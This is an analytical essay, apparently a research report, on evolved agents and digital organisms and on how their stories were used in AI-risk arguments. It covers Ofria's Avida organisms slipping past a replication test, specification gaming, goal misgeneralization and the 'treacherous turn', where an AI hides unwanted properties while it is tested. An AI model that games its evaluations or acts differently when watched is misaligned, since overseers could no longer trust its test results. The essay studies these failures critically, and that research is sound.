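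That agent's evaluator rarely received a number below 8, so its ratings of the lower states meant little. For example, it rated state 6 above state 4, although 4 scores +1 and 6 scores 0. If its predictions were corrected, the agent in state 3 would accurately predict states 4, 5 and 6, but it would most likely choose 6 and do worse than before. Transplanting one of these networks into another agent could give a similarly misleading result, because an agent's two networks had evolved to suit each other's errors.

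### Why learners need a substitute for fitness

Nolfi and Floreano (1999), in *Learning and Evolution*, give a general reason to expect standards that differ from fitness. Evolution works from one number for a whole life, such as the count of offspring or the final score, which comes too late for the individual to learn from. The individual's senses supply information throughout its life, but this information shows only very indirectly how well the individual is doing. Evolution can connect the two by turning some of the sensory information into a signal that the individual learns from.

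In 1991, Peter Todd and Geoffrey Miller showed that agents with very simple networks could evolve their own motivation. According to Batali and Grundy, the networks had only three nodes, and the creatures evolved to detect features of their surroundings that correlated with fitness. The relationship between the accuracy of the creatures' internal signal and their use of it was U-shaped, so they did not always use a more accurate signal more. The result is hard to generalize because the networks suited the task unusually well.

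In 1993 Stefano Nolfi and Domenico Parisi evolved networks that generated a more detailed training signal. An evaluation network only signals approval or disapproval, but these auto-teaching networks contained nodes that acted as an internal teacher, supplying the output that the rest of the network should have produced. Batali and Grundy report that the evolved teaching signals were unpredictable but useful, and that here too behaviour gradually changed from learned to innate. Such signals are harder to interpret as goals because they specify what the agent should do now, and an observer may find no single outcome that they all serve.

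An agent can even learn a different task from the one it is selected for. In an experiment that Nolfi and Floreano describe, 100 simulated animals looked for ten pieces of food on a grid, and the 20 that ate most left five copies each. During life, each animal also learned to predict how its view of the nearest food would change when it moved. The animals were not selected for good predictions, but populations that learned to predict improved faster and became better at finding food than populations that did not. Prediction was not an evolved goal, because the experimenters chose the task and the animals did not use their prediction errors to choose between moves. But the experiment shows that a learning signal can raise fitness without measuring it.

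Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto made the argument more general in 2009 and 2010. They asked which reward function leads to the highest fitness when given to a particular agent in a particular range of environments. No reward works better than fitness itself for an agent with unlimited ability to learn and plan, but a different reward can work better for a limited agent by compensating for its limitations.

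For example, suppose the forager's score is the amount of food it eats, and it rates squares by that score, giving 1 to the square with the food and 0 to every other. When the food is five squares away, both neighbouring squares rate 0, so the forager stays where it is and starves. A forager that rates squares by smell finds 1/6 where it stands and 1/5 one step closer, so it keeps moving toward the stronger smell until it reaches the food. Smell doesn't count toward the score, but an agent that looks only one square ahead needs a guide like it. If the agent could examine the whole strip before moving, it could use the score directly.

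A difference between an agent's standard and its fitness is therefore not necessarily a fault. Selection on food eaten would favour the forager that follows smell, which is the outcome the experimenter would want.

### Small-world with the scores swapped

Batali and Grundy measured such gaps directly by comparing each state's rating with its score. The rules of each world stayed the same throughout every run, so the experiments did not test how the agents would behave if the world changed. The following is a constructed extension of small-world.

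An agent that has learned small-world well moves two states on from a multiple of 4 and scores 0, then moves two more to the next multiple of 4 and scores +1. It averages +0.5 along this path. The published experiment instead averaged scores over one move from each of the 16 states, which would give this agent 12/16, or 0.75.

If the two scores are swapped, so that multiples of 4 score −1 and the states just after them score +1, the agent's evaluator does not change, because it never had access to the scores. It still rates multiples of 4 as good, so the agent follows the same path and averages −0.5, or −0.75 by the published method. The agent could score as much as before by aiming one state further on, but nothing in its training would teach it to do so.

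An agent that merely lost its competence would do better. If it moved at random, the good and bad states would roughly cancel out and its average would be about 0. An agent born with random habits and the old evaluator would also start near 0, but learning would lower its average towards −0.5 as it got better at reaching multiples of 4. An agent with a fixed reflex could follow the same path from the start, but its average would not show that decline.

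A proper test changes the conditions and leaves the fitness function alone. Whether the swap does this depends on what the states represent. If multiples of 4 stand for a once-nourishing berry that has become poisonous, the score still measures health and only the world has changed. If the experimenter has decided to reward something else, the function itself has changed, and the low score shows only that the agent cannot detect the new rule.

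An experimenter can avoid the problem by leaving every score as it was and changing what an action does. In small-world, actions 0 and 3 always have the same effect, so action 3 could be redefined to leave the agent where it is. The published agent that approved of states 2, 10 and 14 had learned to take action 3 on state 10, which originally moved it to state 12. With the new definition, it would stay on 10. Its evaluator rates state 10 at 1.000, so training would strengthen that choice, and the agent would keep scoring 0 at every step when it could earn +1 at every step by moving to 12 and staying there.

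These are predictions from the published ratings and the training rule, and they can be tested. Small-world is simple enough to rebuild from its two rules, and Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo have published their code for the larger world. An experimenter could let a population evolve in the larger world, make the plants poisonous, and see whether agents with an inherited taste for plants learn to seek them out.

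## Organisms that behaved differently when tested

Ackley and Littman built a separate evaluator into each agent, so an experimenter knows where to look for the standard the agent judges by. Charles Ofria's digital organisms had no evaluator, but their behaviour looks more calculating, because they replicated quickly in their usual environment and stopped replicating when his software tested them.

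### Organisms that earn processor time

Ofria's experiment ran in Avida, an open-ended world of self-copying programs. *Does self-replication imply evolvability?* (2015) describes selection in Avida as implicit, because faster replicators have a better chance of leaving offspring.

The researcher does have some influence on selection. The organisms can read numbers from their surroundings, and *Evolution of genome size in asexual populations* (2015) explains that a program earns extra processing, the equivalent of energy, by performing logical operations on them. This lets it run its code and replicate faster. *Evolution of genetic organization in digital organisms* describes selection as coming from both the organisms' own need to reproduce and rewards imposed from outside.

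Ofria was studying how organisms evolve to cope with high mutation rates. According to *Evolution of digital organisms at high mutation rates* (2001), selection at these rates favours the group of related genotypes with the highest average replication rate. A slower organism can therefore beat a faster one if more of its mutants still work. Ofria wanted to study this robustness separately from the benefits of performing tasks, so he tried to stop the organisms from replicating faster.

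### Three versions of the filter

According to Lehman and colleagues, his system paused each time a mutation arose and timed the new organism's copying in a test environment, isolated from the rest of the population. It deleted any mutant that copied itself faster than its parent and kept the others. Replication rates held steady at first but later began to rise.

Ofria eventually found that the test environment always supplied the same input numbers. Some organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received those numbers. The rule eliminated only mutants that replicated faster than their parents, so a mutant that didn't appear to replicate at all passed the test.

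The rule may explain why the rise came late, although Lehman and colleagues do not list the mutations involved. Suppose a mutation makes an organism halt on the test numbers. This hardly slows it in the ordinary world, where that exact input rarely turns up, and it passes the test because it is slower there than its parent. From then on, the test cannot detect improvements in its descendants. A descendant with a mutation that doubles its speed in the ordinary world still scores zero in the test, the same as its parent. The test would remove improvements from every other line of descent, so this one would gradually take over.

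Ofria next gave the test environment the same random distribution of inputs as the ordinary one. That helped, but replication rates kept improving, because organisms now performed the accelerating tasks only some of the time. Avida's language includes conditional instructions, so a program could use the random inputs to decide whether to perform a task, for example by performing it only when a number it had read was odd. About half the time, it would skip the task during its test, appear no faster than its parent, and survive.

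Losing half of one's kind sounds like a heavy price, but a made-up example shows how quickly a line can recover it. Suppose that half of these mutants pass and that those that pass grow 10% faster per generation than ordinary organisms. Relative to an ordinary line that began with the same number, their number after n generations is:

0.5 × 1.1ⁿ

This ratio is 0.97 after seven generations and 1.07 after eight, so they make up the loss in a little over seven. After 20 generations they are more than three times as numerous. The loss happens once, because the system tests new mutants but not exact copies, while the advantage recurs every generation.

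In an experiment on high mutation rates, however, many offspring are new mutants. If the fraction of new mutants is u, and each again has a 50% chance of being eliminated, the line's relative growth per generation falls from 1.1 to 1.1 × (1 − u/2). This is above 1 only if u is below about 18%. If u is higher, part-time performance is an advantage only if it brings a larger gain in speed.

Ofria's final version worked. It tracked replication rates along each line of descent and eliminated, in real time, any organism that would otherwise have out-replicated its ancestors. This probably worked because an organism could no longer survive by replicating slowly on one particular occasion.

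### Exploitation of a filter

Lehman and colleagues classify this story as a case of a misspecified fitness function, and it fits the definition of fitness exploitation well if we treat the filter as a pass-or-fail score. Ofria wanted replication rates to stay constant, but the organisms passed the filter even though their rates changed.

Ofria's organisms differ from Thompson's circuit, although both did what was wanted under test conditions and not elsewhere. The organisms really were slow in the test environment, but Ofria had no interest in how fast they replicated there. He used that isolated environment only to measure their replication rates, which he needed to stay constant in the main population. The organisms had been living and evolving in that population all along, so it was not a new condition for them. Thompson, by contrast, wanted his circuit to work in the laboratory where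 he tested it.

The isolated environment had the same role as the simulator in Sims's work. It is s in the formula F(x) = m(s(x)), the stand-in for the real conditions, and its fixed inputs made it a poor one. Randomizing the inputs corrected s, but m was still faulty because the system measured behaviour only once, and that behaviour varied from one occasion to the next.

Unlike Sims's towers, Ofria's organisms faced two opposing pressures. The filter eliminated mutants that were faster everywhere, because their speed showed in the test, while those that were slow everywhere lost out to faster competitors in the ordinary world. Mutants that were fast only outside the test avoided both outcomes, so the two pressures together favoured the difference in behaviour that surprised Ofria.

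### A goal hidden during testing?

On the rival interpretation, the organisms had the goal of replicating and concealed it during the test. Their behaviour changed just where a change was useful, and when Ofria blocked one way around the filter, another appeared that served the same purpose. An observer who assumed that the organisms were trying to replicate as fast as possible without being caught would have predicted both results, which satisfies the weakest definition of a goal. Lehman and colleagues come close to this interpretation when they describe the organisms as "playing dead" before what amounted to a predator.

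However, the population kept evolving ways around the filter, while individual organisms did not adapt to it. An organism that halts only on the old test numbers will perform its tasks when it gets random ones, and the filter will eliminate it. Part-time performance came from new mutations in other organisms. An individual also had little chance to learn what the test was for, because the system tested it when it arose as a mutant and then either killed it or returned it to the population.

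Selection can explain the halting without any of the organisms representing the test's purpose. If many mutants each halted on a different number, the filter would remove the improved descendants of those whose numbers never appeared in the test, but not the descendants of a mutant that happened to halt on the number Ofria used. The successful organism needs only an instruction that compares its input with that number. If Ofria had eliminated the slow mutants instead, the same process would have favoured organisms that sped up on the same number.

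Lehman and colleagues describe another case of concealment, one in which hardly anyone would suspect a goal. In Aevol, a different system, researchers evolved organisms that secreted a substance useful to their neighbours, then increased the fitness penalty for producing it. Most populations soon lost the genes for secretion, but some consistently kept them. In those populations, the secretion genes often overlapped with genes essential to metabolism, so a mutation that removed a secretion gene was likely to damage an essential one too. The account is titled "Costly Genes Hiding from Natural Selection", where "hiding" means only that the genes were in a place where selection could not easily remove them.

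Selection has also produced animals that do have goals, and Ackley and Littman's agents had both an evolutionary history and an internal evaluator. Selection can explain how the organisms in this section behaved without a hidden goal, but they may still have had one. Attributing one to them requires evidence beyond the behaviour that selection already explains.

### Success without a score

In Avida, an organism's actual fitness is its success at leaving descendants, which here included getting past Ofria's filter. Halting during the test raised this fitness, and so did performing tasks part of the time. The organisms' behaviour was therefore consistent with their fitness and conflicted only with Ofria's wish for constant rates.

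Actual fitness can differ from the score even in runs with an explicit fitness function. Lehman and colleagues report that evolved programs often fill up with junk code that has no effect on what they do. The junk adds nothing to a program's score, but it makes random changes less likely to hit a working part, so more of the program's offspring are as good as their parent. Selection over several generations favours such programs until they become so large that they slow the whole run down. Robustness was not part of the scoring rule, but it mattered because the procedure copied programs imperfectly.

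### The parasites in Tierra

Thomas Ray designed his system, Tierra, to have no scoring rule. *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes runs that began with one self-copying program of 80 instructions, usually in a memory with room for 60,000 instructions. When the memory was about 80% full, a routine called the reaper began to kill programs, mostly the oldest and those that had made the most errors. A program could write only in its own memory and that of the copy it was making, but it could read and run any other program's code.

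To find a routine, a Tierran program gives a short pattern instead of an address, and the operating system searches in both directions for the nearest complementary pattern. The ancestor marked the start of its copying routine with 1100 and its own end with 1110. A single flipped bit could turn the first mark into the second. The program then measured itself as 45 instructions long and produced offspring without the copying routine. These offspring, which Ray called parasites, cannot reproduce alone, but if a complete program lies within the search limit, generally 200 to 400 instructions, they find and run its copying routine.

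The parasites don't harm their hosts directly, but they compete with them for space and processor time. When hosts become scarce, most parasites can't find a copying routine, and their errors move them up the reaper's queue. The hosts then recover, so the two populations rise and fall in cycles. Later, some hosts evolved resistance to the parasites, and some parasites evolved ways around it.

A Tierran parasite exploits its neighbours, but it doesn't exploit a fitness function the way Sims's towers did. Tierra had no score to raise, and Ray had deliberately let programs run one another's code. The parasites also didn't frustrate his aim of producing increasing diversity and complexity. In one experiment, he started with 20 self-copying programs of different sizes and turned mutation off. After 30 million instructions, only eight sizes remained. When he repeated the run with a parasite added,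 16 sizes remained after 35 million instructions, including the parasite. One comparison is not much evidence, but it suggests that parasites helped maintain the diversity Ray wanted.

Ray writes that creatures in such a world "invent their own fitness functions". He means that each organism's chances of surviving and reproducing come to depend on the others around it, so that once parasites exist, resistance to them becomes an advantage. A fitness function in this sense is a fact about an organism's circumstances, not a standard inside it. Ray also quotes Peter Cariani's warning about robots that devices which develop their own criteria may be of little use to people, because those criteria might diverge from ours. The warning would apply to the creatures' effects on Ray's plans, but it isn't evidence that any creature evaluates anything.

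Even without a score, an experimenter's settings can favour some organisms. Ray could choose how a program's share of processor time depended on its length. Equal shares favoured small programs, such as parasites, which are little more than half the length of the ancestor. If another experimenter had chosen equal shares in the hope of getting compact programs that could copy themselves unaided, the parasites would have been an unwelcome result, much like an exploit, although their code and behaviour would have been the same.

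### The indolent cannibals of PolyWorld

Larry Yaeger's *Computational Genetics, Physiology, Metabolism, Neural Systems, Learning, Vision, and Behavior or PolyWorld* describes simulated organisms that see their surroundings, move, eat, fight and mate under the control of neural networks. Two organisms that overlap can have offspring if both signal that they are ready to mate. An organism that dies turns into food.

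One kind that appeared repeatedly became known as the "indolent cannibals". They stayed close to their parents and offspring, and they mated with their neighbours, fought and killed them, and ate the remains. They were most common in early versions, in which parents did not have to give their own energy to their young, so every birth brought new energy into the colony. After Yaeger required parents to supply this energy, the cannibals appeared only occasionally, near the corners of the world.

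When Yaeger stopped the dead from turning into food, groups like these still evolved. He concluded that the main benefit of crowding was a ready supply of mates, rather than the food that their name suggests.

The free energy resembles the simulator errors that gave Sims's swimmers extra speed. Sims was scoring speed, however, so the errors gave his creatures false scores. In Yaeger's world only reproduction counted, and by that standard the cannibals' offspring were real. Yaeger wanted his artificial life to be as close as possible to real life, but his accounting of energy was a poor model of living things. As with Ofria's filter, the problem was that his model didn't fit his purpose, and the organisms again did well by actual fitness.

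PolyWorld used a scoring rule at the start of some runs. Until a population could sustain itself, the system could breed replacements from organisms that scored well on eating, mating, moving, living out their full lifespan and dying with energy left. An organism that raised this score in some useless way would have been exploiting a fitness function in the ordinary sense. Yaeger says that once births kept the population going, there was no fitness function except survival. The same behaviour could therefore count as an exploit early in a run but not later. Yaeger doesn't report which of the cannibals' ancestors, if any, were selected by score.

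### Observations that could reveal a goal

The simplest further experiment on Ofria's organisms would have been to give them the old test numbers in the ordinary world, where halting brings no benefit. An organism with a fixed response to those numbers should halt there too. If it kept replicating, it must have been using some other cue to distinguish the ordinary world from the test, and that cue would need to be identified.

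A more demanding experiment would let one organism live through several tests and sense the consequences of its behaviour in each. The experimenter could then introduce unfamiliar inputs, or start eliminating slow replicators instead of fast ones. An organism that switched from halting to replicating quickly within its own lifetime, and adapted again when other rules changed, would be pursuing survival or replication in a fairly robust way. Ofria's results show such flexibility only in populations, across generations of mutation. Failing this test would not rule out a goal, because the organism might only lack the ability to learn.

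The experimenter could also read the code. A typical Avida ancestor has only about 50 instructions, and even a longer descendant is far easier to trace than a large neural network. If the code contained a comparison with the test number followed by a jump past the copying loop, that would be enough to explain the halting. A stored value would be evidence of a goal if it tracked the organism's prospects of replicating, if several different behaviours depended on it, and if changing it redirected all of those behaviours as the experimenter had predicted. Lehman and colleagues report no such analysis, so their account supports exploitation of a filter and gives no independent reason to infer a hidden goal.

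Something like this intervention happened to the parasites in Tierra. Some hosts, which Ray called hyper-parasites, evolved a copying routine that did not return control to the parasite that had called it. Instead, it loaded the host's own location and size into the parasite's processor, which from then on copied the host as competently as it had copied the parasite. This closely resembles the result one would hope for after replacing an agent's internal standard, but the replaced values specify only where copying begins and how far it goes. The parasite doesn't use them to choose between courses of action, so they are at most a standard as minimal as a thermostat's set temperature. The operating system carries out the search that finds a host.

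PolyWorld's organisms are better candidates because they have more to choose between. Yaeger defines an organism's "desire" to mate as the activity of the neuron that triggers mating, which is a command and not an evaluation. The learning rule has no evaluator either. It changes the connection between two neurons by an amount proportional to (a₁ − 0.5) × (a₂ − 0.5), where a₁ and a₂ are their activity levels, whether or not the organism just did something useful. The network does receive the organism's energy level as an input, so an evaluator could in principle evolve from that.

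The cannibals show little evidence of an inner goal, since an organism that can hardly steer would also stay near its parents. An experimenter could test for one by moving a cannibal away from the colony, placing a barrier in between, and seeing whether it finds its way back. A later population is a more promising case, because its members followed other organisms and circled food as if held there by a magnet. Yaeger thinks that an attraction to bright or moving objects would be enough to make them follow others, and he writes that the networks behind this behavior "have not been analyzed, and most definitely should be".

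## How the stories were used in arguments about AI risk

Early popular accounts of artificial evolution included little about the goals an evolved system might have. They focused more on the fact that nobody could explain how such systems worked. Other writers warned about the systems' goals, often reusing the same few stories.

### Minds that nobody can analyse

In *Evolving A Conscious Machine*, a 1990s article in *Discover*, Taubes describes a pub lunch with Adrian Thompson and his Sussex colleague Inman Harvey, a self-described evolutionary roboticist. Harvey argued that people find it hard to think of machines as conscious because engineers can trace everything a designed machine does. Nobody could trace the workings of an evolved robot, so people would more readily accept that it was conscious if it acted as though it were.

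Thompson refused to draw any such conclusion from his tone-detecting circuit. "I don't think the work I'm doing says anything about it," he said, and he warned that extrapolating to human matters leads into "philosophically dodgy areas". When he finally agreed to discuss the question, he said that evolving a conscious machine might be possible, but that it would probably take an extremely long time and he didn't think anyone knew how to do it.

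Taubes extends the circuit example to minds, suggesting that if evolution worked with trillions of components instead of 100, the resulting machines would think in ways as inscrutable as a person's. The circuit gives this some support, since Thompson never fully explained its mechanism. But anyone with an oscilloscope could see what it did. The circuit had no goals, so the failure to explain how it worked is not an example of failing to know what a system pursues.

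A later post on the discussion site LessWrong, *Surprising examples of non-human optimization*, uses the evolved circuits in the same way. It mistakenly calls Layzell's oscillator an oscilloscope, and predicts that much of our technology will become impossible for humans to understand. Its opening argument doesn't mention goals either.

Others were already considering whether evolution could produce a mind. In *Re: Genius dogs*, a message to the Extropians mailing list, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defended his suggestion that a genetic algorithm or learning rule short enough to write on the back of an envelope might achieve superintelligence, given enough hardware and unlimited interaction with the world. His suggestion did not specify what goals such a system would have.

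### Yudkowsky's chess tournament

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, uses a thought experiment to consider what an evolved mind would want. Someone makes many copies of a basic AI, mutates them blindly and keeps the ones that play chess best. Yudkowsky expects whatever goals the AI started with to "collapse into the simplest and most efficient one", which is to win at chess. Even an AI that began with a desire to reproduce, and played chess as a means to that, would eventually lose the desire, because the desire would not improve its play.

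He was partly attacking the assumption that anything evolved must want to survive. The chess player would evolve an instinct for protecting its pawns but none for protecting its own memory, because no opponent ever threatens it. He argued that human goals centre on the self because selection has acted mainly on individuals since our ancestors were "competing chemical blobs". A designed mind has no such history, so in his view it needn't be selfish, although he expected organisms that evolved by eating one another to be.

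The chess player's inner goal matches its fitness function, but people want more from a superintelligence than good chess, so the mismatch is between the score and their wishes. This argument therefore depends on evolution producing an inner goal that matches the score quite closely, and the lamp-and-food forager shows why that is doubtful. Selection may remove goals that contribute nothing, but it doesn't favor one goal over another when both have always earned the same score. An AI that wanted to win and an AI that wanted the referee program to announce its victory would do equally well in the tournament.

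Yudkowsky proposed two safeguards: the tournament should reward any feature of the AI that is to be preserved, and it should include training scenarios with different contexts so that the AI stays sensitive to context. This is close to the distinction between correcting the rule and correcting the trials, so the claim that early writers confused the two failures does not fit this passage. He doubted that any test could offer contexts as varied as the real world, and he called undirected evolution unsafe. But he thought that a project with many safeguards, such as evolving components separately and protecting the goal system from mutation, "would probably work out okay".

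None of this relied on stories from artificial evolution. The closest thing to such a story in the discussion of goal systems is about Eurisko, a program by Douglas Lenat that wrote rules of thumb and rated their worth. One rule rose almost to the maximum rating of 999 by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever a highly rated conjecture appeared. Another rule was that all machine-made rules were terrible and should be eliminated, and it happened to be one of the first that Eurisko eliminated. Lenat eventually put a small part of the code where the program could not change it.

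The first rule is a clear case of exploitation, since it earned its rating without discovering anything. Yudkowsky puts it in the same class as a self-modifying system that ruins its own goals, and calls the combined problem "literally the oldest problem in Friendly AI". Here he does conflate exploiting a score with corrupting a goal. This is partly excusable, because the ratings were both the score that rules competed for and the standard by which Eurisko judged its own work, so a rule that corrupted the score also corrupted the nearest thing the program had to a goal. In most evolutionary runs, the score and the goal are separate.

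Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* uses evolution mainly to discourage readers from imagining AI as human. Evolution gave people everywhere the same basic emotions, which makes it easy to forget that another kind of mind might lack them. He gives the example of magazine covers on which a giant insect carries off a woman in a torn dress, which wrongly assume that an insect would find her attractive. The argument is a good reason to expect that an AI's motives could be very unlike ours, but it doesn't show that they would differ from what its makers intended.

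The same chapter contains an early description of what Shah and colleagues later called goal misgeneralization. Yudkowsky repeats the story of a neural network that the US Army trained to spot camouflaged tanks, but which learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones instead. The labels were correct, but the weather in the training photos had always matched whether tanks were present. He then applies this to an AI that learns from pictures of smiling people and ends up valuing tiny images of smiles. He is less precise about evolutionary programming. He says that it produces code that usually does what was asked under the conditions tested but may also do something else, which could mean an exploit, a capability failure or an unintended goal.

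### Bostrom's circuits and his account of values

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the evolved circuits to a much larger audience. They appear in a box in the tenth chapter, where he discusses whether people could build a superintelligence that is only a tool. He introduces them as solutions that met the user's formal criterion in a way the user had not intended. The box covers Thompson's circuit, the evolved radio, and circuits that, in his words, "sensed" whether someone was monitoring them with an oscilloscope. According to Layzell, those circuits were using the oscilloscope as a path to 0 volts, so the word "sensed" makes an electrical dependence sound like perception.

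His box also includes an experiment with live flour beetles. Biologists selected whole groups for small population size, and the populations did shrink. The beetles became less fertile and developed more slowly, as one might have hoped, but they also ate one another more. This is at least close to exploitation, because the measure allowed a method that a person with benign expectations would have ruled out.

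Bostrom distinguishes two ways a powerful search could go wrong. It might find a solution that meets the criterion but that nobody intended, or the software might plan its own search and decide, for example, to acquire more computers and remove anyone who could interrupt it. He mentions the circuits right after describing the second danger, to show how strange the solutions of an open-ended search can be. They illustrate only the first danger, because no circuit planned anything. Bostrom agrees that the searches of the time were too weak to be hazardous.

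Two chapters later he considers evolving an agent with good values, and refers readers back to that discussion. He warns that evolution might satisfy the formal criterion without meeting our implicit expectations, then writes: "The risk would be avoided if we could specify a formal search criterion" that captured all our goals. He doesn't think anyone knows how to specify one. But the fitness function isn't the only problem, as that sentence implies, because even a perfect function can leave an agent's goal undetermined, as it did when every door in the maze was red. A criterion would avoid the risk if it examined the agent's goals directly, but not if it only tested the agent's behaviour in a limited set of trials.

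Bostrom's book also contains an example of an evolved inner goal diverging from fitness, in a chapter on economics. He observes that a healthy sex drive once made people act in ways that spread their genes, but people today use birth control and seldom volunteer as sperm or egg donors. He uses this example to discuss population growth. When he discusses evolving an AI's values, he mentions that evolution produced human values but not that those values diverged from what it selected for.

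Later writers mostly reused the radio example. The Conversation's *what is superintelligence?* reprints Bostrom's account of it, including the description of the algorithm as "MacGyver-like", to illustrate surprising solutions to design problems. How We Get To Next's *Animals vs Robots* calls the example a passing reference in Bostrom's book but a particularly useful way to explain the issues to people outside AI. It does help explain that a score can reward the wrong thing, but readers who find it in a book about superintelligence may think it shows more than that.

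### Lists of misbehaving machines

By 2015 people were collecting such cases. The LessWrong post *Examples of AI's behaving badly* lists them "to motivate thought on how AI's could misbehave". One simulated cyclist was rewarded for moving towards its destination but not penalised for moving away, so it rode in tiny circles near the start. A football robot was rewarded for touching the ball and learned to vibrate beside it. Sims's falling creatures came up in the comments.

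Not every item on the list was an exploit. Programs that seemed to tell men from women from photographs of their irises may have been detecting mascara. If so, the fault was in the sample of photographs. One commenter objected that the examples were "all task specific problem definition issues" that arose while people tuned their algorithms, though he granted that they showed how things could get out of hand. He was right about the cyclist and the footballer, but mascara could mislead a program even if its task and score were correctly defined.

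Several commenters doubted the tank story, and one traced it to a video in which the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky blames a difference in how two rolls of film were developed. Another checked the claim that computer-controlled ships in the game *Elite Dangerous* had crafted superweapons. He found a programmer's explanation that pointed to an ordinary networking bug, and no sign that the ships had learned anything. Simonite (2018), in *Wired*, nonetheless lists the game as a case in which algorithms exploited flaws in the rules "to invent powerful new weapons".

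Simonite also reports that an AI species evolved to live by eating its own children. This is presumably PolyWorld, where Yaeger found that similar groups formed even when the dead provided no food. Simonite uses such cases to warn of a realistic danger, that of choosing the wrong measure. For example, an AI that manages an electricity grid might cause a blackout because its operators told it to save energy. Jeff Clune, who helped organize the Lehman collection, told Simonite that seeing these systems' creativity makes one "recognize their power and danger".

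In 2018 Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, began keeping a central list of examples of "specification gaming", which means satisfying the letter of a specification without achieving what its author intended. Of the two failures in this report, the term covers only the first, exploited fitness functions. Lehman and colleagues give much the same diagnosis in their section on misspecified fitness functions, where they describe the mistake as "confusing the map with the territory", the map being the measure.

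Some readers of the Lehman collection were less careful. *The many ways AIs behave badly*, the sequel to the 2015 post, stresses that its examples are things current agents do, rather than theories about a future superintelligence. It separates solving a proxy from exploiting a bug, and adds a category for cheating on tests. Its example of cheating is agents "playing dumb on a test so that they could get a higher score afterwards". These are evidently Ofria's digital organisms, and "so that" implies they acted with a purpose, which the experiment provides no evidence for. A LessWrong reader likewise took the story to show how easily a program can become its programmer's adversary.

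Ofria's organisms behaved differently inside and outside the test, as an AI system would in a treacherous turn, but no individual organism learned to do so. The term comes from Bostrom's book. Muehlhauser (2021) defines it as a case in which an AI system learns to detect when it is being tested, changes its behaviour to hide its unwanted properties, and shows them when the test is over.

Other responses focused on the measure being optimized. The mathematician Terence Tao pointed out that the location of a function's maximum can be very unstable, so an approximation that is good in typical cases may have its maximum somewhere else entirely. For example, suppose a test rates a million designs out of 100, and every rating is accurate to within one point except for a single worthless design, which gets 102. The test describes the designs almost perfectly, but a search for the highest score will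 pick the worthless one. This explains exploitation better than another anecdote would, without any assumption about goals.

Lehman (2019), in *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety*, gives the most careful treatment by someone from evolutionary computation. He takes five safety problems from a 2016 paper by AI researchers and looks for each in artificial evolution. Sims's towers are his main example of reward hacking, which is essentially the AI researchers' term for fitness exploitation. He treats failures caused by changes in conditions after training as a separate problem, but he doesn't distinguish between a robot that loses its competence under those changes and one that competently pursues the wrong thing.

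Lehman comes closest to describing the inner-goal failure when he notes that a search can have the correct objective and still settle on behaviour that does not match human values, but he gives no example from an evolutionary run. He also explains that such failures do little harm in simulation because most simulated worlds contain only what the task requires. A failed fitness function wastes little more than the experimenter's time, and the experimenter cannot learn from a robot that is unable to damage anything what damage it might do elsewhere. He finds encouragement in biology, where evolution produced empathy, moral instincts and fear, each of which helps with a problem that AI safety researchers face.

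### From unwanted results to unwanted goals

Put together, these texts invite an argument that few of them state in full:

1. Artificial evolution has produced results that its experimenters did not want.
2. Artificial evolution, or something like it, could produce a mind.
3. Therefore that mind would have goals that its makers did not want.

The exploitation stories establish the first premise, but they don't show how often exploitation happens. They are irrelevant to the second premise. The best evidence for that one is that natural evolution produced human beings, but the computation required is still a serious obstacle. Yudkowsky guessed that the chess tournament might produce a superintelligence if it ran at about 10²⁵ operations per second.

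The conclusion still doesn't follow, because the first premise is about results and the conclusion is about goals. Sims's towers were an unwanted result, but they had no goals. Omohundro (2008) defines an artificial intelligence as a system with goals that it tries to accomplish by acting in the world, and he applies this definition to sufficiently powerful systems of any design, including genetic algorithms. This fills part of the gap, because an evolved AI then has goals by definition, but whether anyone would object to them remains open.

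Some readers thought Bostrom's argument about tools filled the gap in another way, by treating a strong enough search as more or less a goal in itself. In *Superintelligence 16 tool AIs*, which records a reading group on his book, participants asked whether search processes and goals are basically the same. One was fairly sure that no agent would emerge from running an ordinary constraint solver, a program that finds values satisfying a list of conditions. Evolution illustrates the difference, since the search that produced the towers selected for speed without giving the towers any goal of their own.

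The argument becomes valid if we add the premise that an evolved mind will pursue whatever its fitness function rewards. The exploitation stories are then relevant because they show how easily an experimenter rewards the wrong thing. Yudkowsky makes roughly this argument about chess. Bostrom similarly assumes that if a reinforcement learning agent has a final goal, it is to maximize future reward.

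Adding a different premise also makes the argument valid. Suppose an evolved mind will pursue something that only coincided with a high score during the run, and that its makers would not want it to pursue elsewhere. Then even a perfect fitness function won't protect them, and stories about bad fitness functions are irrelevant. The two premises lead to opposite predictions about the same mind, since it would pursue the score under one and a substitute under the other. A writer who relies on both should explain when to expect each outcome.

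Support for either addition has to come from creatures with some internal standard, which the towers, overflowing brakes and empty lists lack. The creatures available mostly favour the substitute. The mayflies on the bridge follow polarized light, and the evaluation networks that Batali and Grundy evolved often matched the true scores poorly. But the mayflies may have only a reflex, and Batali and Grundy's worlds had just 16 states. These cases show that a substitute can evolve, but they are weak evidence about what would happen in a mind able to understand how its makers were scoring it.

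The exploitation stories may still support this second version a little. Experimenters repeatedly failed to foresee which feature of the test would matter, and people who are bad at predicting what a score will reward are probably also bad at predicting which cue a mind will adopt as its goal. This is a reason to be cautious about the makers' foresight, but it doesn't indicate what the mind will want. The stories also support warnings that apply whether or not the software has goals, such as Simonite's example of an electricity grid going dark.

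### Selection in the market and selection in training

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, uses evolution differently. He argues that companies and users will keep copying the most successful AIs, so natural selection will act on AIs after they are built and will tend to favour selfish and deceptive ones. In this argument, the selection pressure itself causes the harm, whatever the designers intended. *The selfish machine*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, agrees that the market weeds out unsuccessful AIs but denies that this is enough to make the surviving ones selfish. It points out that cases of natural selection vary in how faithfully the replicators copy themselves and in how gradually fitness changes with small mutations, and that the minimal conditions for selection do not specify either. Yudkowsky's chess player supports the same doubt, because selection for chess would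 not by itself produce a survival instinct.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, returns to the process that builds the AI. Its chapter on unintended goals, "You Don't Get What You Train For", relies mainly on evidence from natural history. Selection favoured ancestors who liked energy-rich food. Their descendants like ice cream, but also sucralose, which tastes sweet and supplies almost no energy. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that nobody who knew only what selection rewarded could have predicted these tastes.

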